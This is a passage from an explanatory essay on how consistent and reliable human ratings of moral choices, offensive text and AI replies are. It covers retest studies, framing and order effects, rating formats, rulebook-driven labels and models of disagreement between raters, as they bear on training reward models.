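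Boerstler and colleagues accept that a person who switches answers needn't be inconsistent if she is indifferent between two patients, but add that this would hardly reassure the patients. Close calls are also the cases developers most need, because a person's answers to easy cases, though reliable, reveal much less about how she weighs one consideration against another.

### When the priorities change

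Six repeated scenarios can show that a person's answers changed, but they're too few to show whether her priorities did. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then took 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Two models will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers corrected for that:

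model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Momentary wavering would be just as common after two days as after eight, so the decline suggests that some people's priorities drifted slightly.

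A model fitted to 60 choices is imprecise even if the person is perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this imprecision by simulating participants who always followed the same rule: favour the patient who has waited longer, then the one with more dependents, and so on. In their larger study, models from different sessions of one simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs. Models from different sessions of one real person agreed on 80%, so over half of the apparent change would have appeared even if the person's preferences had stayed the same. The 80% agreement was only a little higher than the 73% agreement between models of two different people.

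Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median of each measure, to see whether different people changed in different ways.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also relied on fewer features, but began with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
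| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their relative importance |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half the participants count as unstable on each measure. The groups are still useful for studying what a change means.

Nora, an invented participant from the top row, pays attention to life expectancy, children, waiting time and drinking in her first session. By the fifth, she looks almost entirely at life expectancy. After comparing several hundred patients, she may have decided that nobody should be denied a kidney for having been a drinker. Or she may have got tired of reading eight rows of figures and settled on the one that mattered most to her. An AI system should follow her later choices if she learned something, and her earlier ones if she was tired. But both histories can produce exactly the same choices. Her speed wouldn't show which happened either,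 because people answer faster both when they're tired and when they've made up their minds.

The people who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may think that a life-and-death decision calls for weighing everything afresh. Participants who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those whose fitted models stayed stable, which weakly suggests that they thought less. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and need to collect reasons as well. The team did ask people who finished all five sessions to describe how they decided, but only at the end, and Nora's account of how she decides now may not explain why she used to decide differently. Retesting her after a month's rest might help show whether she had been tired or had learned something, since only the effect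 of tiredness should wear off.

Instability also made people's choices harder to predict. Two kinds of neural network, each trained on one person's choices, made more mistakes for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 16 percentage points for the first kind, which resembles a reward model. GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on half of everyone's choices together, had a gap of only 5 points but made more mistakes than the other two in all four groups.

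Some of those extra mistakes were unavoidable. If a person gives her usual answer to a scenario 80% of the time, even the best possible model will be wrong about 20% of her answers. More worryingly, for people who were unstable on both measures, a model's error rate rose as the choices it predicted got further from the session it had learned from. This happened for three of the four sessions the researchers tried, and the trend was weaker in the fourth. Ordinary wavering would keep the error rate level, so these people probably did change how they decided, whether for good reasons or bad.

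### Offensive language

The kidney studies state the facts about each patient, but online comments can be ambiguous, which may make raters less consistent. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark texts as offensive or not offensive and do three other language tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Two weeks later the same workers labelled the same texts again. Thirty workers began the study and 16 finished it. On offensive language, workers' second labels matched their first 74.4% of the time. An earlier hate speech study by Abercrombie and different colleagues found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

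A worker who labeled texts by coin toss would match her own earlier labels 50% of the time. One who marked 80% of texts as offensive without reading them would match herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. On offensive language, workers' kappa with themselves averaged only 0.27, and kappa between different workers was 0.05, barely better than chance. Each worker's labels weakly reflected something particular to her that lasted two weeks. The same kappa calculation for the evenly divided kidney scenario gives roughly 0.6.

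Much of this inconsistency comes from the choice of texts. For each task, Abercrombie and colleagues picked 50 texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. Raters should agree with themselves more often on ordinary material, most of which is easier to judge. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main annotator relabelled 500 comments as toxic or not and matched the original labels 97% to 98% of the time, despite having marked nearly 10% of them "maybe". That's only one person, but the contrast with 74% suggests that self-agreement varies across harm-related tasks.

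Across all four tasks, the least consistent of Abercrombie's 16 workers matched their own labels 67.5% of the time and the most consistent 81.5%. Someone guessing evenly among the available labels would have averaged about 42%. So every worker in this small group was sometimes inconsistent but did better than guessing. They were closer to a group of slightly inconsistent raters than to a mix of reliable raters and people guessing at random, although each worker may have been sure about some texts and unsure about others.

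Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement to explain why raters disagree. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with one another, they probably hold different views. If they aren't consistent with themselves either, the text may be ambiguous or the work careless. By this reasoning, 18% of the offensive-language texts showed a difference in viewpoint and 30% showed ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. To check, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed (their kappa for the offensive-language texts was 0.26), and their final classification didn't explain how consistent the raters had been. Khurana and colleagues' distinction between ambiguity and genuine difference of view still makes sense, but nobody can yet tell the two apart using only self-agreement and agreement between raters.

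### Comparing AI replies

The retest most like reward model training comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal information. Crowdworkers compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply used facts about them. They answered on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 51 times, or 68%.

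If the people asked twice had picked a side at random the second time, they would have matched their first choice in 50% of cases. The rate would have been about 41% if they had also answered "about the same" as often as participants in the main study did. They did much better than chance, but in about one case in three they no longer preferred the reply they had chosen three days earlier.

Strong preferences seemed more stable. People who had called a reply "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", and the researchers later tested their model only on strong preferences. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in 75 comparisons, but if it is real, it counts against Anthropic's decision to discard the weakest preferences and treat the rest alike. The overall rate is also uncertain. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error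 would run from about 57% to 78%, and the actual range is wider because only ten people made all the comparisons. They were also choosing the reply they would rather receive, which may be easier to know than how much a reply would harm strangers.

People can be much more consistent about AI replies when the question is easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and later scored some of the same pairs in reverse order. Their two scores differed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the kind of similarity. Random scores would have differed by 1.6 points. A rater who forgets her similarity score can reach it again by rereading the two texts, but to repeat a harm rating she would also have to predict the same consequences and weigh them the same way.

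### What people remember

A person may also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it. Suppose a rater has no view on any of the items, but remembers half of her first answers and repeats them to be consistent. If she tosses a coin for the rest, her answers will match 75% of the time, about the rate that Abercrombie and colleagues found. It's hard to believe that anyone remembers half of 200 labels after two weeks, but over ten minutes it's quite possible, especially with striking texts such as insults, which are easier to remember than a table of figures about a kidney patient.

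Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the delay between asking people the first and second time. In one, people matched words in a text to their translations, and became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from a week to a month. In the other, people rated the sentiment of words and phrases, and became less consistent as the gap grew from a few minutes to a few days. Either fading memory or a gradual change in how people judged would explain both results. Asking again after a short gap therefore tends to overstate how stable people's judgments are, but a longer gap gives them time to change their minds for good reasons.

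*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) used unusually long gaps between repeats, from five weeks to ten months. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and sorted the segments into seven categories, three times for each myth. The divisions fell in much the same places each time, but agreement on the categories was poor (kappa between 0.17 and 0.29). The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. The study had only one reader, and categorizing myths is very different from rating harmful chatbot replies, but the result makes it harder to blame inconsistent labels entirely on careless crowdworkers.

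Retests are rare in research on language and AI. When Abercrombie and colleagues searched the field's main archive in September 2022, they found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported how consistently raters agreed with themselves. Over half of the 56 concerned machine translation, and only one concerned abusive language, in conversations with chatbots. More than a quarter didn't give enough information to work out how much time passed between the two ratings. Most of the others repeated the items within the same session, when people are most likely to remember their answers.

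A few more retests have appeared since, and existing datasets such as PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, contain some repeated items. In one of the two closest purpose-built retests, 16 people judged offensive texts, and in the other, ten people chose which reply they liked better. Neither covered the harmfulness of AI replies. Anthropic could have measured self-agreement on harm to within about four percentage points by repeating just 1% of its first 42,000 harm comparisons a few weeks later, spread over many workers.

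## Changing the wording, the scale or the question

A retest repeats the same question, so it can't show how people would have answered a slightly different one. Suppose most raters say yes to "Is this reply harmful?" in January and again in June, but would also have said yes to "Is this reply acceptable?" Their answers would be stable, but a developer would learn very little from them. Researchers check for this problem by asking what is in substance the same question in different ways.

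It matters a great deal whether the resulting changes have a direction. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a rating into parts, using ideas from psychological testing. The rating that person i gives item j on occasion t is

rating = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the item's true value, β is error that comes from the item itself (for example, because it is ambiguous), ρ is the rater's lasting tendency to err in some way, and σ is momentary noise. If a new wording raises some people's ratings and lowers others', the change behaves like ρ or σ and largely averages out over many raters. If it raises everybody's rating of an item by half a point, averaging does not remove the change. Nobody could distinguish that half point from β or μ in a dataset that used only one wording.

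### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by changing the wording but not the substance. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

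McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. When different groups saw the two wordings, their average judgments differed by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If half the people in one group approved of an option, a shift that size would bring approval to about 69% in the other. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and many published results were only just statistically significant. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to d = 0.22, which would move approval from 50% to about 59%.

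The shift is systematic. McDonald and colleagues counted an effect as positive only if it followed the original pattern, so random changes would have averaged out to zero. They couldn't tell whether everyone shifts slightly or a few people shift a lot. The effect was the same size online as in person, so there's no sign that online participants are more prone to it.

About 85% of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or variations on it, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about chatbot replies. Some critics also deny that the two wordings are equivalent. For instance, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case preferring that option would be a sensible response to different information.

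Smaller changes in wording may matter less. In *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010), online participants judged 15 stories using one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small. Some difference was reasonable, since the four words don't mean the same thing.

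### How many judgments survive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that their reliability depends on how often a different frame would have changed a person's verdict. She collected experiments on moral judgment, most of which varied the order of the scenarios, and estimated that frequency for each.

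In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read versions of a story in which a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. The buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% of participants rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference to mean that 78% of people would have judged the same in either order. Across the significant effects she found, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She thought this was probably good enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

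The subtraction gives only the minimum number of judgments that could have changed. It assumes that 22% of people would have switched in one direction and nobody in the other. But the percentages would be the same if 34% switched one way and 12% the other, and then 46% of people would have changed their answer. McDonald and colleagues similarly object that the method hides differences between people. Random switching also cancels out when researchers compare two groups, and in the retests of sacrificial dilemmas described above, 8% to 20% of people switched even though the wording stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton's 80% therefore probably overestimates how many individual answers would stay the same.

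It is a better guide to the shared shift. A developer who uses majority labels needs to worry about that shift, because a change of 20 points could turn a 60% majority for "harmful" into a 60% majority for "not harmful".

Giving both versions to the same people avoids the problem with subtraction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Their results don't answer Demaree-Cotton's other main argument. Most framing studies use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects, or none, where people hold strong attitudes. Ratings of bomb instructions should therefore depend much less on the wording than ratings of the lock-picking reply.

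A verdict can also stay the same while its strength changes. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016), a philosophical reply to this line of defence, argues that such changes are a problem in themselves. If a new wording moved a harm rating from 4 to 3 on Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale, the rater would still consider the attack a success, but a model trained on the numbers would learn a different score.

### What came just before

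*Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) suggests that order changes people's judgment of an action only if they normally find it acceptable and have just considered one they find unacceptable. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. When this case came first in a series that ran from the most to the least acceptable action, 32% of participants said that the person shouldn't divert the trolley. When the series was reversed, 68% said so. Opinion about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley hardly changed (76% versus 80%). Each order had only 25 participants, so the exact size of the shift towards condemnation is uncertain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers are no less susceptible to order effects.

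If harm ratings work the same way, a rater who has just read a vile reply may judge the next, milder one more harshly. Or the milder reply may look harmless by comparison, which is a contrast effect. In either case, a developer can show each rater the items in a different random order, which turns a shared shift into random error that averaging can reduce. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a question's wording, because every rater usually sees the same wording.

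### Scoring one item or choosing between two

In a classic 1971 demonstration of the preference reversals described earlier, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the first bet almost always won $4, while the second won $16 about a third of the time. Later the students priced each bet separately. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, although careless answers should have produced both kinds. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

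People make similar reversals about right and wrong. In six experiments with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly causing one death to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw both together. One plausible explanation is that the number of people saved means little without another number to compare it with. Barak Corren et al. (2016) found that seeing two cases together also changed which principles people applied. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man when they consider the cases separately. Considering the cases together led people to treat them alike, either accepting both actions or rejecting both.

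These shifts are consistent in direction, but it isn't obvious which answer a developer should trust. Comparing replies helps raters notice differences they might otherwise miss, but it can also exaggerate differences that would hardly matter to someone who saw only one reply, as users normally do.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the two formats on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year. People scored individual replies from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two replies or called them equal. The instructions for both tasks mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Bansal and colleagues then checked whether people had also chosen the higher-scoring reply.

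In 500 comparisons, the scores and the choices gave the same result only 40.6% of the time, while unrelated answers with the same totals would have matched about 33% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a winner and the other didn't, often because two replies received the same score. A person can give two replies a 6 and still slightly prefer one of them. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

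Some of this inconsistency is probably ordinary disagreement between people, since different people did the scoring and the choosing in the examples that Bansal and colleagues discuss. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's choices matched the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the scores and choices gives 63.1%. The two figures compare somewhat different things, but their closeness makes it hard to say how much inconsistency the change of format added.

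The reversals also have no clear direction. Bansal and colleagues report that people gave higher scores to dense replies but put accuracy first when choosing between replies. But in one of their examples, the people choosing preferred a dense reply and the people scoring marked it down. Without the regularity that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, the reversals look more like a mixture of close calls and differing tastes.

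A shared shift may be easier to see when people compare whole models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by an AI system, and used each to select the best of 64 replies to a prompt. Human evaluators then judged the selected replies against those of a stronger model. When evaluators chose between replies, selecting with the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they scored replies instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The difference under scoring is too small to show that the order reversed, but the choice-trained model's advantage seems to have appeared only when evaluators chose.

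### Recording facts or judging a violation

Instead of asking raters for a moral judgment, a developer can ask them factual questions and apply a rule to the answers. For example, raters could say whether a reply names a weapon or lists steps for using it, and software could mark the reply as a violation if it does either. This is attractive because the factual questions seem easier and less personal.

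Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether asking people about an item's features gives the same labels as asking them whether it breaks a rule. They wrote rules for photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and for online comments. One group of participants didn't see the rule and recorded whether three relevant features were present, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. The researchers counted an item as breaking the rule if it had a prohibited feature. Another group read the rule and judged whether each item broke it.

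The factual method produced more violations. MIT's news office put the average gap between the two sets of labels at 8% for clothing and 20% for dogs, with the other two categories in between. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations than models trained on people's direct judgments. According to a summary by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, the gap remained among items that people disagreed about.

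The shift is therefore towards strictness. People seem to notice a feature without thinking it serious enough to count as a violation. Someone might agree that a dog looks aggressive in a photograph and still let its owner rent the flat, because the dog is only playing. That person's factual answer about the photograph leaves out this leniency, which is part of their view of how the rule should work.

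Rater error is another reason to expect more violations. If one prohibited feature is enough for a violation, every additional question gives raters another chance to tick a box by mistake. If a rater wrongly ticks each of three boxes 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, she will report a violation in 14% of items that have none (1 − 0.95³). With 14 boxes, even a 1% error rate per box would produce false violations in 13% of such items.

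This matters for BeaverTails. Balagopalan's result may not carry over fully, because the dataset's 14 harm categories mix facts with moral judgments such as "non-violent unethical behavior". But the rule for combining the answers is equally strict, and people might have called some of the "unsafe" pairs acceptable if asked directly.

### The rater's own view or somebody's rule

Instructions can also change whose standard a rater applies. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish a descriptive approach, which asks for raters' own beliefs, from a prescriptive one, which asks them to apply a given standard. They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 20 crowdworkers in each of three groups.

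The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and agreement was low (kappa 0.20). The second applied detailed guidelines on hate speech and reached 0.78. A third group judged whether the posts were hate speech using only a short definition, and their agreement was 0.15. Applying a standard therefore raised agreement only when the standard was detailed enough to settle individual cases.

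Ji and colleagues made a similar change to BeaverTails. For the first two weeks, raters judged in one step whether each answer was safe and how it ranked against others. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer was harmful, and about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control. Much of the early ranking data was unusable. The researchers then split the task in two and had raters check the 14 harm categories first. Agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15%.

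Ji and colleagues interpret the increase as better alignment between the researchers and the raters, which is different from finding values that the raters already shared. The rulebook settled many questions that reasonable people dispute. Its violence and incitement category, for instance, included encouraging users to join demonstrations, and the rulebook treated strong opinions on political subjects as unsafe. It also counted a badly wrong account of the events of 6 January 2021 as safe, because the error didn't involve safety, law or morality.

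Suppose one rater thinks joining a peaceful protest is a civic duty and another thinks protests are a menace. Asked for their own views, they would disagree about whether a reply that encourages a user to attend one is safe. If they were following a rulebook that classed such replies as unsafe, they would both mark it unsafe. Their agreement on that item would rise from zero to 100% without either of them changing her mind, and the label would express the view of whoever wrote the rule. Rules like this pull raters with different opinions towards the same answer, which can be stricter than their own on one item and more lenient on the next.

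Agreement can also rise because raters are judging harm more accurately. A clear definition can stop them from confusing harm with rudeness, and checking one category at a time may help a tired rater notice something she would have missed. Neither experiment shows whether agreement rose for these reasons or because raters were obeying the instructions. The BeaverTails comparison is especially weak evidence, because the raters had two more weeks of practice and no other group continued the old task.

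Asking the same people for both kinds of answer would show which raters privately agree with the rule and which are only extending a policy, in Coyne's sense.

The finished BeaverTails dataset suggests how much of the agreement depended on rules. Raters ranking the answers had to put unsafe ones below safe ones and were given some further advice, such as to prefer a neutral answer to a partisan one. When two answers were hard to separate, raters were told to use their "best judgment". Agreement was 61% on these rankings and 82% on the safety labels.

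## Why raters disagree with one another

Raters who aren't given rules for judging harm often disagree, even if they all take the task seriously. They may have different values, in which case a developer who keeps only the majority label throws away useful information. But they may also predict different consequences, read the text differently, use the scale differently or make mistakes.

### A hundred people, 150 prompts

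The most detailed dataset on this question is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, January 2026). It contains 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people in the United States, who each rated the same 150 prompts.

The researchers wanted borderline cases, which most safety datasets lack. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. One example series they gave the model began with a question about how pin tumbler locks work, moved by the halfway point to opening a basic lock without picks, and ended with picking a house lock quickly, quietly and without leaving a trace. They then used a search algorithm to select 150 prompts that covered many kinds of harm, mostly of moderate severity.

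The raters came from Prolific, a platform where people take part in paid research, and earned $15 an hour. They first answered questions about their morals, values, empathy and familiarity with AI. For each prompt, they imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, and scored the harm from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). Between those two examples, they used their own values and judgment. Li and colleagues excluded another eight people who failed attention checks.

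Raters mostly agreed about the extremes. Three clearly harmful prompts that the researchers added as a check averaged 92, and three clearly benign ones averaged 7. Raters disagreed most about prompts that the language model had written to be moderately to highly harmful (0.4 to 0.8 on its scale from 0 to 1). One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm, a question that either a nurse or someone in danger might ask.

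The scale produces some of this pattern. If a prompt's average rating is 92, the standard deviation can't exceed 27 points, because nobody can rate a prompt above 100. If the average is 50, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 points.

### What the raters' traits explain

Li and colleagues then tried to explain the variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean. Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm and the values at stake, explained about 27% of the variance. Raters gave higher scores to prompts about harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to prompts about psychological or social harm.

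Raters' traits explained only about 2%. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The figure rose to about 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, such as political affiliation together with experience of online toxicity.

Values could account for more of the variance in harm ratings than the 2% that raters' traits explain. A rater's education and politics are the same for every prompt, so on their own they can explain why her average rating is higher than someone else's, but not why she rates one prompt above another. If differences between raters' averages made up 10% of the total variance, traits that explained 2% of the total would explain a fifth of those differences. Traits are also crude substitutes for values, since two people with the same schooling,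 politics and empathy score can still disagree about whether adults have a right to know how to pick a lock.

The 7% figure, however, may be too high. Thirteen traits can form 78 pairs, and with only 100 raters, some pairs will seem to matter by chance. The statistical model also had no separate term for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings almost as if 150 similar people had given them. That makes weak effects look more certain than they are.

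Prompt features and traits together left about 69% of the variance unexplained. Some of it must come from lasting views that the questionnaires didn't measure, and some from different readings of the prompts, habits in using the scale, and momentary error. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how large each part is, although a re-analysis checked the ratings for inconsistencies.

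Li and colleagues also tested whether a rater's answers to some prompts helped predict her answers to others. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Random answers wouldn't produce that improvement, so raters do have personal patterns. But a pattern might just be a habit of giving high scores, and the test covered only one sitting of about an hour.

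The model did worse, with an average error of 23 points, when it worked from a written summary of a person's values that it had inferred from the same 100 ratings. Li and colleagues think the summaries leave out some of what drives people's judgments. It's also possible that some differences between raters aren't differences in values.

### Do similar people agree?

If values drive disagreement, people who share a culture or a moral outlook should agree with one another more than with outsiders. Lora Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset, published in 2023, to study such differences in ratings of chatbot safety. In one part, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Christopher Homan and colleagues found in this data that combinations of race and gender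 helped predict the ratings, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women.

With that many ratings per conversation, researchers can estimate to within about 12 percentage points the share of raters who consider it unsafe. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) prioritized breadth instead in *D3CODE*, recruiting 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. Each person scored 40 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Half the comments were ones earlier raters had tended to disagree about.

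Raters from the same region agreed with one another only slightly more than with raters from other regions. Agreement was low in both cases. On a measure similar to kappa, it was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between them. The gap was largest for sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement within the region was 1.36 times agreement with outsiders, and there was no gap for the region that includes China.

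Davani and colleagues also compared people by their moral outlook. Participants responded to 36 statements about six moral concerns, such as care, authority and purity, and the researchers sorted them into six groups with similar answers. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Members of one group agreed with each other 1.46 times as much as with outsiders, but in another group the ratio was only 0.75. These results don't fit well with the idea that harm ratings follow from a person's general moral values. But a broad questionnaire may miss the values that affect the ratings, such as a belief about whether mocking a religion insults its followers. The comments also appeared without the conversations they came from, so raters could easily have interpreted them differently.

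Some of the apparent cultural splits in the data may be due to chance. For example, most raters in four regions found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, and most in the other four didn't. With as few as three ratings per region, one person can reverse a region's verdict. If each region's verdict were a coin toss, the eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time.

Experienced raters also disagree about toxicity, so carelessness among crowdworkers is unlikely to be the whole explanation for such low agreement. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) asked two teams of experienced raters, ten people in all, to rate 50 comments. Agreement on toxicity was 0.27 in one team and 0.40 in the other, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 in several pools of crowdworkers who had rated larger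 sets. The experienced raters agreed much more about profanity (0.59 and 0.81), so they evidently read the comments with some care but differed over whether they were toxic.

### Separating lasting differences from passing error

Chew and colleagues, whose formula helped describe the effects of wording, extend it to cases where people may have different standards. Instead of one true value μⱼ for item j, each person i has her own:

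μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here δ is the lasting difference between her view of the item and the general view. It is added to the three sources of variation in the earlier formula: the item (β), the rater's general tendencies (ρ) and momentary noise (σ). Pluralists mainly want to preserve δ, but ρ can also reflect a value. For example, someone who thinks AI systems should be very cautious may rate everything as more harmful.

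Suppose Leila and Tom rate the prompt about opening a lock without picks, once in January and once in June. Here are two ways it could go:

| | January | June | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, if both are steady | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Tom, if both are steady | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Leila, if both waver | 30 | 66 | 48 |
| Tom, if both waver | 70 | 34 | 52 |

The two raters' January ratings are 40 points apart in both cases, so a researcher with only one rating per person couldn't tell the cases apart. With two ratings per person, the researcher can estimate the noise from the gap between each person's own ratings. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. In the steady case, each person's ratings differ by 4, so the noise variance is 8. The two raters' averages differ by 36, so the variance between the averages is 648. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, so noise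 accounts for about 4 of the 648 and a lasting difference between the raters accounts for the other 644. That lasting difference makes up 99% of the variance between single ratings, which is 652 (644 plus the noise variance of 8).

In the wavering case, the noise variance is 648. Noise alone would give the averages an expected variance of 324, but their actual variance is only 8, so the data show no sign of a lasting difference. Real estimates use the same calculation but need many more people and items.

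If Tom is consistently stricter than Leila about this prompt, he may object to lock-picking advice in particular, or he may give high scores to everything. His ratings of other prompts would help show which. But even a consistent difference on one kind of item can come from a mistake. Chew and colleagues imagine two raters who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly misses it. Their ratings of sarcastic items regularly differ even though they share a standard. To discover this, a researcher would have to point out the sarcasm to the rater who missed it and ask whether they stand by their label.

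Chew and colleagues tested their framework on a dataset where people did review their labels. Four people decided whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They approved most labels, but some people were stricter than others, and some were especially likely to accept the reasoning of particular others in the group. Chew and colleagues interpret this as evidence of different but coherent readings, but caution that people who share a shortcut or similar training would produce the same pattern. Some of the pattern could also come from people favouring their own explanations.

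In 2021, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed disagreement deconvolution, a way to correct existing datasets. They assume that every rater has a primary label for each item, the one she would give most often if asked repeatedly. They estimate how often people depart from their primary labels, use that estimate to remove temporary errors, and then compare an AI system's answers with the corrected labels.

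A simplified version shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of people whose primary label is "harmful", and f the chance that anyone gives the other label on a particular occasion. The share of "harmful" ratings will be

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f

Suppose 30% of ratings call a text harmful. The share of workers who actually consider it harmful (s) depends on how often workers give a rating they don't mean (f). When Abercrombie and colleagues retested workers on offensive texts, the workers matched their own labels about 74% of the time, which corresponds to an f of about 15% if everyone slipped equally often. Then s is (0.30 − 0.15)/(1 − 2 × 0.15), or about 21% rather than 30%. If f were 30%, s would be zero, and every "harmful" rating would be a slip.

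Gordon and colleagues found that a lot of disagreement remained after the correction. A toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against the usual combined labels but only 0.73 against individuals' estimated primary labels, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that gap would remain even with a better classifier, because a single answer can't match people who consistently disagree. But the correction removes only inconsistent errors, so a rater who always confuses harm with rudeness would keep her label.

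### Different answers that can both be right

Raters can also give different answers without disagreeing. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) studied this in Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators analysed each comment. They described the main toxic idea it implied, including whom the idea was about and what it claimed about them, instead of giving a single toxicity score.

One English comment about the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey discussed whether God was punishing the country for its president's religious politics. One of the three annotators wrote that it implied harm to Muslim Turks, while the other two described bad behaviour by the president or his government. All three descriptions fit the comment, but each annotator had to choose one main implication.

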